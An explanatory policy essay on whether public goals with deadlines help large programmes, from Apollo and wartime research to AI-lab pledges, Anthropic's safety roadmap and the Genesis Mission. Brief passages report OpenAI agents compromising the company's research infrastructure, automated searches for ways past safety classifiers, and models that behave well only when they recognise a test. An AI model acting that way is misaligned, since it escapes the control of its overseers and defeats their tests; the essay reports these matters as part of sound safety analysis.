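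In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used the space race to test Mazzucato's claim about wider gains. Their data covered manufacturing in large American urban counties between 1947 and 1992. NASA hired companies that were already good, so comparing counties that received its money with counties that did not would be misleading. Kantor and Whalley instead used the CIA's declassified reports on Soviet rockets and satellites to list the technologies a space programme needs, and searched American patents from before 1958 for industries and places that already worked on them. They then compared growth in those places with growth elsewhere, before and after the race began.

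Companies in the places NASA's spending favoured grew by 35 to 50%, but neighbouring industries and counties gained little, and productivity did not clearly rise. Each dollar NASA spent added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), Kantor's employer, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that Apollo mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development.

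The 30-cent figure is uncertain. A 2023 draft of *Moonshot* put the gain at $1.60 per dollar, about the same as other government spending. A fivefold change between two versions of one study suggests that the number depends heavily on how the economists calculate it. Both versions find that productivity did not spread, so that finding is more reliable. But the method compares places with each other, so it cannot detect a benefit that reached every county equally, such as better computer chips. The study also leaves out universities, NASA's own laboratories and everything outside manufacturing.

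Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, reached the opposite conclusion. They traced which later patents cite space patents, directly or through other patents, and used the results in a model of the whole economy. They estimate that a dollar of space spending in the 1960s eventually added $2.20 to output, after discounting later gains. This method can pick up nationwide benefits, but only by assuming that the model is right and that a citation means the later invention built on the earlier one. Their "space" patents also come from an industry category that includes ordinary aircraft, so part of the gain may come from aviation.

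The effects of research during the Second World War are easier to see. Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development signed over 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth roughly $7.4 billion in today's money, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). In *America, Jump-started* (2023), Gross and Sampat used records of the inventions the office funded and found that the places and technologies that received the money kept producing more patents, high-tech companies and jobs until at least the 1970s. One such place was Route 128, the technology belt around Boston. Some of this growth may have moved to the funded places from elsewhere instead of adding to the national total.

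The wartime office spread its money over thousands of projects in fields such as radar, where much was new, while Apollo bought one system from engineers who largely knew how to build it. That difference could explain why the wartime office left broad gains and Apollo did not, but two studies with different methods cannot establish it. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examined all significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. It found that increases in non-defence research later raised business productivity, with very high returns, but found no similar gain from defence research. This result supports public research spending in general but does not show whether it works better with a deadline.

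### When a research budget jumps

Moonshots often bring sudden increases in funding. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, then kept it almost flat. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, the success rate for grant applications then fell from 30% to 12%, and many young scientists hired during the boom could not find permanent posts. The agency's overall figures show a smaller fall, to about 17% in 2013.

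Part of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose every grant pays out evenly over four years and the budget grows by 15% a year, which doubles it in about five years. Each year the agency can fund new grants from the growth in its budget and the money freed by expiring grants. When growth stops, only the money from expiring grants is left, and those grants were awarded when the budget was much smaller. The money for new grants drops by about a third in a single year, even though the budget hasn't been cut. Meanwhile, the boom has trained more scientists, who also apply for grants.

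The article also found that sudden jumps in federal research budgets usually fade, and agencies return to their earlier rate of growth. NASA fell below its earlier rate after Apollo. A large, temporary increase suits a programme that needs to build something once better than it suits a field of research, because training a scientist takes a decade or more. The article shows the side effects of the doubling but does not estimate what the extra research discovered, so it does not show whether the money was well spent.

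### Hard goals and very hard goals

Psychologists can assign goals at random, which historians of moonshots cannot do. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who led this research, reported in 2002 that people given specific, difficult goals had performed better than people told to do their best, across more than 100 tasks and over 40,000 people. The typical gain was between 0.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. At 0.5, the average person with a hard goal does better than about 69% of those without one. In a 1975 field study, drivers had been loading logging trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. After managers set a goal of 94%, loads rose to about 90%.

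Unlike the drivers, who already knew how to load a truck, people who are still learning a task can do worse when given a performance goal. Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman found this in a 1989 experiment with US Air Force trainees on an air traffic control simulation. Thinking about the target probably used up the trainees' attention. The result fits the difference between Apollo, where the basic science was largely known, and the campaign to cure cancer by 1976, where it was not. But an experiment on individual trainees is only weak evidence about national research programmes.

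Very hard goals have more mixed effects. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Michael Shayne Gary and colleagues (2017) had people run a simulated company with either a moderate goal or one that few could reach. A few people with the very hard goal did extremely well, but many others abandoned it for an easier one, or took bigger risks and then struggled to avoid bankruptcy. The very hard goal did not improve average performance, but it widened the spread of results. That is bad for a company that has to survive, but might be acceptable to a government that funds many teams and needs only one to succeed. The participants played alone at a computer, with no colleagues or voters involved and no real money at stake.

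### When a deadline passes

Companies' climate targets are another large sample of public promises with deadlines. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (about 9%) missed their targets, and 320 (31%) stopped mentioning them before anyone could learn the result. The remaining companies, about 61%, reported success.

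Announcing a target brought companies better press coverage and higher environmental ratings. Missing one had no measurable effect on share prices, ratings, the tone of press coverage or shareholder proposals, and the press noticed hardly any of the failures.

The true failure rate depends on the 320 companies whose targets disappeared. If all of them missed, about 39% of the companies failed, but some may have replaced an old target with a stricter one. The pandemic also cut emissions in 2020, so some companies probably met their targets by luck. These were voluntary promises with no hearings or auditors to check them, and a government programme that spends public money would be harder to abandon quietly.

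### Apollo by each test

| Sample | What counted as success | Share that succeeded | Apollo by that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg's projects (over 16,000) | On budget, on time and with the expected benefits | 0.5% | Fails: 27% over Webb's estimate |
| Finished government missions (20) | The paper about it describes a success | 80% | Succeeds |
| Company climate targets (1,041) | The company reports meeting its target by 2020 | About 61% | Succeeds |

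These samples are of little use for testing whether a clear goal and a public deadline help a programme succeed, as Apollo's admirers usually conclude. Nearly every road and dam in Flyvbjerg's data has a clear goal and a planned opening date, and every climate target has a deadline, so there are few cases without them to compare. The high failure rates show that a clear goal is not enough, but the same projects might have done even worse without one.

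The review of missions includes programmes without deadlines, but it is too small to show whether deadlines matter. Suppose ten of the 20 finished missions had deadlines, ten did not, and all four failures were in the group without. Even if every paper had judged its mission correctly, all four failures would fall in one group or the other by chance about one time in eleven.

The studies of space spending also address a different question. If Kantor and Whalley are right, politicians should stop promising that a moonshot will pay for itself through new technology, but their result doesn't show whether Kennedy's deadline got astronauts to the Moon sooner. To find that out, researchers would need a register that recorded each programme's goal, budget and completion test at the start, so that programmes that quietly disappeared would still be counted.

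## 2023–2026: AI goals with public deadlines

AI would be a good place to start such a register, because most of its goals with public deadlines are less than four years old. The table lists the main ones. In most cases, the organisation that set the goal also decides whether the goal has been met.

| Goal | Set by | Due | Resources promised | Who checks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
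| Solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI | OpenAI, July 2023 | July 2027 | A fifth of the computing power it had secured | Researchers in the field, whom OpenAI had to convince | Team dissolved in May 2024 |
| Publish a safety framework | 16 companies, May 2024 | February 2025 | None | Anyone | About ten published one |
| Automated research intern | OpenAI, October 2025 | September 2026 | No stated amount | OpenAI | OpenAI declared it met |
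| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | No stated amount | OpenAI | Open |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals | Anthropic, February 2026 | April 2026 to July 2027 | No stated amount | Anthropic | Mixed |
| Double the productivity of American research | US government, November 2025 | About November 2035 | Whatever Congress votes each year | Energy Department | Open |

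### Four years to solve alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up a team called Superalignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

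OpenAI said that meeting this goal would require a solution with evidence that convinced outside machine learning and safety researchers, so it could not declare success itself. OpenAI did not say how many researchers it had to convince.

The promise of computing power was harder to check. Fortune reported that OpenAI never made clear whether the team would get 20% every year or 20% in total over four years. The share applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

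In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligent AI. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it anything close to 20%. OpenAI did not publish figures that would confirm or refute this, but Leike's public account agrees with the anonymous ones.

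The team did not get the resources or the time, so its work shows little about whether four years was long enough. Congress could also have cut Apollo's funding, but it voted on that funding in public every year. OpenAI could abandon its goal without a vote, and it continued alignment research in other teams without the 2027 deadline. In September 2026, ten months before that deadline, its new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

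### Safety frameworks by the Paris summit

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks from its most capable models, at what level it would consider those risks intolerable, and how it would keep them below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

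About ten of the 16 had published a framework when the Paris summit opened. Several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in the last ten days, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months and took six. In March 2026 Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation in Britain, counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including two that had joined the pledge after Seoul (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Few others seem to have written one after the deadline.

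The deadline required only that a document exist, which is much easier to check than its quality. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, marked the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be catastrophic. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so the low marks do not mean they broke the pledge.

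Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company may protect its weights well and keep the details secret, so these scores measure disclosure better than security. Most of the commitments had no date, so the researchers had to decide how much a company should have done by 2025.

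### OpenAI's research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave two more dates in an October 2025 livestream. He said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal.

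OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term, measured the results and published the assessment itself.

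Part of OpenAI's definition was already public in March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could handle tasks lasting a few days. But at that time the company wanted an "autonomous" intern, and by September it was describing one that worked under human direction. How much easier this made the goal depends on how much direction the system needs.

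#### The evidence

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps. The company published several measurements of this work:

- By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using agents that would cost over $600 a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth over $7,000.
- Agents were running for 3.1 working days for each day of human work. Before June the figure had been below one.
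- The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.
- Agents succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January.
- Researchers were asking other teams for less technical help, and one team had stopped holding sessions to provide it.

The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, though Kahn took it to mean that they produce more than three days of research output for every day that people work. A researcher who leaves four agents running through an eight-hour day adds four agent-workdays, even if none of the results are usable. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same distinction, noting that the figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures suggest, and that its computing power had also grown, which could explain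 some of the extra experiments.

The success rates are the results most relevant to the definition. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition includes longer tasks, of a few days. OpenAI did not state what success rate would have counted as missing the goal.

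The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI's definition requires only that the system can do some tasks of this length, and human interns also need steering. But nobody outside the company had a way to show that it was false. OpenAI could have collected research problems that had each taken its staff several days, fixed a pass mark in advance and asked outsiders to grade the agents' answers.

#### March 2028

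OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards its 2028 goal of an automated researcher, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In August 2026 high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced, so the goal depends on the kind of work researchers have delegated least. OpenAI has published no test for whether the goal has been met, and the term "a legitimate AI researcher" is even vaguer than "intern".

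The deadline may also conflict with safety. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. It still announced the intern on time. OpenAI promises to slow or stop work that it cannot make safe enough, and admits that it does not know how to fully automate AI research safely. Its chief scientist hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. If OpenAI misses the March 2028 deadline because it stopped for safety reasons, that could be the right decision, but it would count as a miss just as a technical failure would.

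### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began keeping a public roadmap of its safety goals. The roadmap was part of a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. The old policy had implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version dropped this commitment because the company thought that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic (2026) instead offered regular risk reports and "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and promised to grade its progress publicly. It hoped that public dates would force its departments to work together.

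Anthropic had already extended a deadline after missing it. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months so that staff would not rush the tests, according to its record of policy changes.

Anthropic had logged 12 updates to the roadmap by 19 October 2026, and the table shows what happened to each goal.

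| Goal | First date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three security "moonshots" | 1 April 2026 | Logged as met on 2 April |
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| First results from the moonshots | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | May date moved to 30 September; then "broadly achieved" |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
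| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired on 19 October |
| Automated search for ways past safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Close monitoring of all AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October |
| Proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open; set in October |
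| Framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open; set in October |

#### Goals met

The two goals for April were easy, and Anthropic had been "highly confident" of meeting both. It had to choose some security projects and write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, since keeping it helps to detect misuse. After the report, it had six weeks to set a new goal on data retention or announce that it would not. On 5 May it decided not to, because it was already starting a major project on the subject and thought that other internal processes would keep the work moving. This met the terms of the goal, but it weakens the case for the roadmap, since the public dates were supposed to keep such work moving.

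Anthropic counted its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals, towards the July policy goal. It logged the goal as met a week after the deadline.

Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the goal it met early. The company uses filters called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it pays outsiders who find ways past them. The goal was to build a method that found weaknesses at least as well as all these people combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company tested an automated system on eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

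That is a clear comparison with the test Anthropic set eight months earlier, though not an exact match, because the best single entry may be weaker than all the entries combined. Anthropic judged that its findings were stronger overall too, but has yet to publish the details. The result also suggests that attackers with a similar system could search for weaknesses much faster than people can.

#### The delayed moonshots

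Anthropic chose two security projects. In the first, it would build a small version of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls, to see how much this slowed people down. The second would let it check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights and not from a version an attacker had altered.

An inventory and a first cost estimate for the secure environment were due on 15 May. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September, which gave the team about six months for a job it had expected to take six weeks. The company preferred to spend the staff time on ordinary security improvements, which it thought would reduce risk more, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. For almost three months, one part of the roadmap gave the new date as 15 September, which Anthropic corrected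 in July as a typing error. That explanation is credible because the company's log entry from May had already given 30 September.

In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the main parts of the first project. It had made the inventory and built test environments, but had set the physical controls aside in favour of other work. Its archive marks the goal as completed, which is fair for the inventory, the part with a deadline, but generous for the project as a whole. Anthropic also now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, an idea it doubted in May.

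Anthropic declared the second project fully achieved. It had a working prototype running on its live systems, but it also renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification" (inference means running a trained model to get answers). Anthropic explained that proof was a narrower approach than it needed. A reader who had expected a proof could reasonably call this rescoping.

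#### The retired goal

Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The goal for October was to make training follow it more systematically. Anthropic first promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the changes, and called the edit a clarification. If Anthropic changed the text in January and deployed the model in June, the new wording would move the publication deadline from April to September.

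On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the constitution up to date, tested its models against it and used interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in its assessments. But it had tested its own safety arguments less thoroughly than intended, and had stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

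Anthropic did not mark the goal as met or missed, but it missed part of the goal as originally worded. Its reason for ending the check is sensible, but the check looked only for problems that Claude could detect, so finding none may mean either that the data had none or that Claude could not see them. Anthropic publicly admitted the shortfall, unlike the companies that had quietly dropped their climate targets, and promised to publish more about what goals it should set for alignment.

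#### The critics, and the goals still open

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it mostly positively, partly because the roadmap reveals more about Anthropic's plans. They still object that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They suggest that it could commit to a minimum staff or budget for each goal. Such a minimum would have exposed OpenAI's broken promise to Superalignment earlier, if somebody had published the figures.

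The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company. He also thinks its safeguards for automated research do not address the main danger, that AI could improve itself too fast for anyone to control. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the new policy among actions that he thought contradicted Anthropic's warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the changes gave the company necessary flexibility and that it had made large sacrifices for safety in other decisions (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

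Flexibility is a good defence of the May delay, because Anthropic gave its reason before the deadline and moved the staff to other security work. It is a weaker defence of the retired goal, which Anthropic changed after the deadline.

Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it chose its dates with that forecast in mind. It expected to have finished most of the roadmap by then. Such a forecast is a better reason for a date than a national anniversary. But the broadest security goal is due in July 2027, which may be after the risk it is meant to reduce has arrived. In October Anthropic expanded that goal to include the physical security of its data centres and the security of its computing platforms.

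The two new policy goals partly answer Mowshowitz's complaint, because one concerns the pace of AI development. Anthropic must publish either a proposal or its reasons for not making one, so it can fail only by publishing neither. It will probably publish a proposal. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

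### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to speed up research with AI, using the department's 17 national laboratories and their supercomputers. Officials compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. McKenzie found the mission's best-known goal, doubling research productivity, in the department's press release at the launch, though Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, described the goal as a later addition.

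#### Doubling what?

Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the Genesis Mission, has described its goal in different ways. In March 2026 he wanted to double the productivity and impact of spending on science (Axios, *What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). In June he applied the goal to America's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026). Companies do most of that research, so the broader goal depends mainly on people outside the government's control.

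Neither version comes with a way to measure productivity. Counting scientific papers per dollar would be easy, but AI can write papers, so the number could double without any more discoveries. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used a stricter measure for the whole economy:

research productivity = growth rate of economic productivity ÷ number of effective researchers

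"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that American research productivity, measured as productivity growth per researcher, had been halving about every 13 years, because the country needed more and more researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. On the trend that Bloom and colleagues found, research productivity would instead fall to about 59% of its starting level over the decade. Doubling the 2025 level would therefore put productivity at about 3.4 times the trend level, while doubling the trend level would put it only about 17% above 2025. The National Cancer Institute faced the same choice of baseline when it promised to halve cancer deaths by 2000, and it specified its baseline in writing.

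The measure is also flawed because research can take many years to affect the economy, so discoveries made in 2034 would hardly show by 2035, and because economic productivity changes for reasons unrelated to research. A fairer approach might be to settle on a few measures now, such as the time and money needed to find a new battery material that meets a set specification. Gil has named narrower goals that would be easier to check: quantum computers that are not prone to error by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

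#### The first year

The executive order set much nearer dates. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission, and the department published 26 on 12 February 2026. The secretary had until late March to plan how to protect the mission's data and until about the middle of the year to demonstrate a first version of its computing platform, according to FedScoop. Wilkinson reports that the department had unveiled the platform by the mission's first anniversary. These dates gave officials something to deliver early, but meeting them does not show that research has become more productive.

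The department announced its first $320 million of awards in December 2025, mostly to its own laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). When it invited proposals from universities and other institutions, it received more than 5,000, two and a half times its previous record. In June it agreed a $1 billion partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). By November about 70 organisations had joined its consortium, and it had chosen teams to work on some of the challenges.

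About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to AI models. The companies' share may be worth less than it appears, because part of it is their own products. The $7.5 billion total is less than 1% of what the country spends on research in a year.

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft allows up to about $468 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". He wants Congress to establish it in law, because a ten-year goal that rests on an executive order can easily disappear when the president changes, as Constellation did.

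Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Taking money from productive research elsewhere would count against any gain toward the doubling goal.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. One pledge was to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, as described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

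The White House added deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Like the Seoul deadline, the December deadline tests only whether something exists, and some of the companies will find it easy to meet. By mid-October Anthropic had given a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, the kind of access its own employees have, and was working with two other evaluators. The value of an audit will depend on what the auditors can see, who pays them and whether they can publish what they find. Anthropic says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess, but Anthropic's practice does not bind the other five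 companies.

The companies will have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some may have hired the wrong auditors if the standards turn out to be demanding. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses either date risks criticism but no legal penalty.

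## Whether the Apollo and Manhattan models fit AI

The Genesis Mission invokes the Manhattan Project but works mostly through existing laboratories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had asked for something more ambitious. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. Others would rather copy Apollo, or spend the money on AI safety.

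### The proposals

The commission's plan has less in common with the Manhattan Project than its name suggests. It asked Congress for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a priority rating that would require suppliers to fill the programme's orders first. Private companies would do the work, as contractors did for Apollo. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but the recommendation had no deadline or budget.

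In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue for an Apollo-style AI programme rather than a Manhattan-style one. Chessen works at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Martell used to run AI at the Defense Department. They estimate that either historical programme would cost about $100 billion a year at today's scale. Because AI has many uses, unlike the bomb, they think the United States will gain most by spreading it through the economy. They also warn that a secret military project would make the public suspicious of AI, just as the link with weapons made people suspicious of nuclear power. Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, fund technical approaches that companies neglect and build power stations.

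The policies in Chessen and Martell's plan may be good ones, but they don't follow Apollo's model closely. Kennedy set a single task with a deadline, while Chessen and Martell list seven aims and set no deadline. Their plan looks more like the energy programmes of the 1970s, when officials had several goals at once.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) is a detailed proposal for a crash programme on safety. The government would make the top companies share safety research and disclose their plans in confidence. Ordinary commercial work could continue freely, but companies building slightly stronger models would have to accept outside audits. Companies could train the riskiest models only in government data centres cut off from outside networks. The government would also build models too expensive for companies, so that it could discover their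 dangers years early. The proposal put the cost at several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million at most that it had cost to train GPT-4. By 2025 Chessen and Martell thought that training one model might cost $100 billion by 2027, so a government would now need far more money to stay ahead.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She disagrees with the common criticism that AI is too different from nuclear weapons for such comparisons to help, and argues that if a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI, that is also worth knowing.

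### Is the science known?

Martin and Halina wrote in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb's builders had about fifty years of physics to rely on, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Levin and Maas argued in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) that this matters for spending because money speeds up research when scientists can split a problem into well-defined parts and work on them all at once. They could do this for the bomb by 1942. In 1932, the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have listed the parts of the problem.

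Levin and Maas called the stage at which a crash programme would work the "runway". In 2020 they doubted that AI had reached it, partly because no AI laboratory was raising even a few billion dollars a year. Funding has since grown. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, compared with the $80 billion that Levin and Maas gave as the modern equivalent of peak annual spending on Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

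Investors can be wrong, as DARPA was in 1983, but AI's abilities have also grown quickly. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reports that Anthropic's Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which is unrelated to NASA and tests AI models for deception. Scientists still have no full theory of intelligence, but engineers have made a lot of progress without one.

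Alignment is at a much earlier stage and lacks the knowledge that made the Manhattan Project possible. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) called for wartime urgency but conceded that nobody had "any idea how to align an AI with social values". Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, asked for a crash research project on the threats from AI, but wrote that researchers could not even define alignment. According to the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, such a project requires a limited set of concepts and tools that give a rough route to the goal. Richard Nelson had earlier made a similar point about the limits of the Moon landing as a model.

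General Groves did not know which way of making bomb material would work, so he funded several. The same uncertainty is a good reason to fund several kinds of AI safety research. But Groves could compare his methods by measuring the uranium or plutonium they produced. Safety researchers have no equivalent measure, so a crash programme could spend money for years without learning which approaches to drop.

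### Can anyone tell when the goal is met?

The first test explosion, in July 1945, showed that the Manhattan Project's bomb worked. AGI would be harder to recognise. The commission defines it as AI "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also says it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Engineers could meet the first standard long before the second.

Alignment is harder still to confirm, because tests can reveal failures but cannot rule out future ones. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, they would still see this result about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. They could not confidently rule out that rate, at which a model handling a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in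 tests as in use, but a model that recognised a test might behave well only during it. Hobbhahn warns that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading.

Some parts of the safety problem are easier to check. Inspectors can check whether a data centre is connected to outside networks, and hired attackers can try to break in. Interpretability is an intermediate case. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2. Only about 1,000 explanations (0.3%) accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

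| Safety goal | Possible completion test | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a data centre | Inspectors and hired attackers find no way in or out | Staff could smuggle a model out |
| Explain what a model's neurons do | Explanations account for 80% of the behaviour of half the neurons | The danger could lie in the other half |
| Make AI reliably do what people intend | None that researchers agree on | Nobody could be sure the programme had succeeded |

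A government could reasonably set a date for isolating its data centres, but promising aligned AI by a set date would repeat the mistake of promising to conquer cancer by 1976.

### Who is the customer?

The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket. The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, thinks the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project fails on this point. He traces today's AI to search engines and advertising software. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, and Wall Street now helps to finance it.

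Companies that build more capable AI already have buyers, unlike the synthetic fuel plants of the 1980s. A government race to AGI would mostly add to work that investors already fund. Safety research has a weaker market. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that companies are not racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that perform worse but are easier to understand. The government could buy this kind of work, as NASA bought cargo flights, if it could specify what it wanted. Public money would probably make more difference in safety research than in a race to build AGI.

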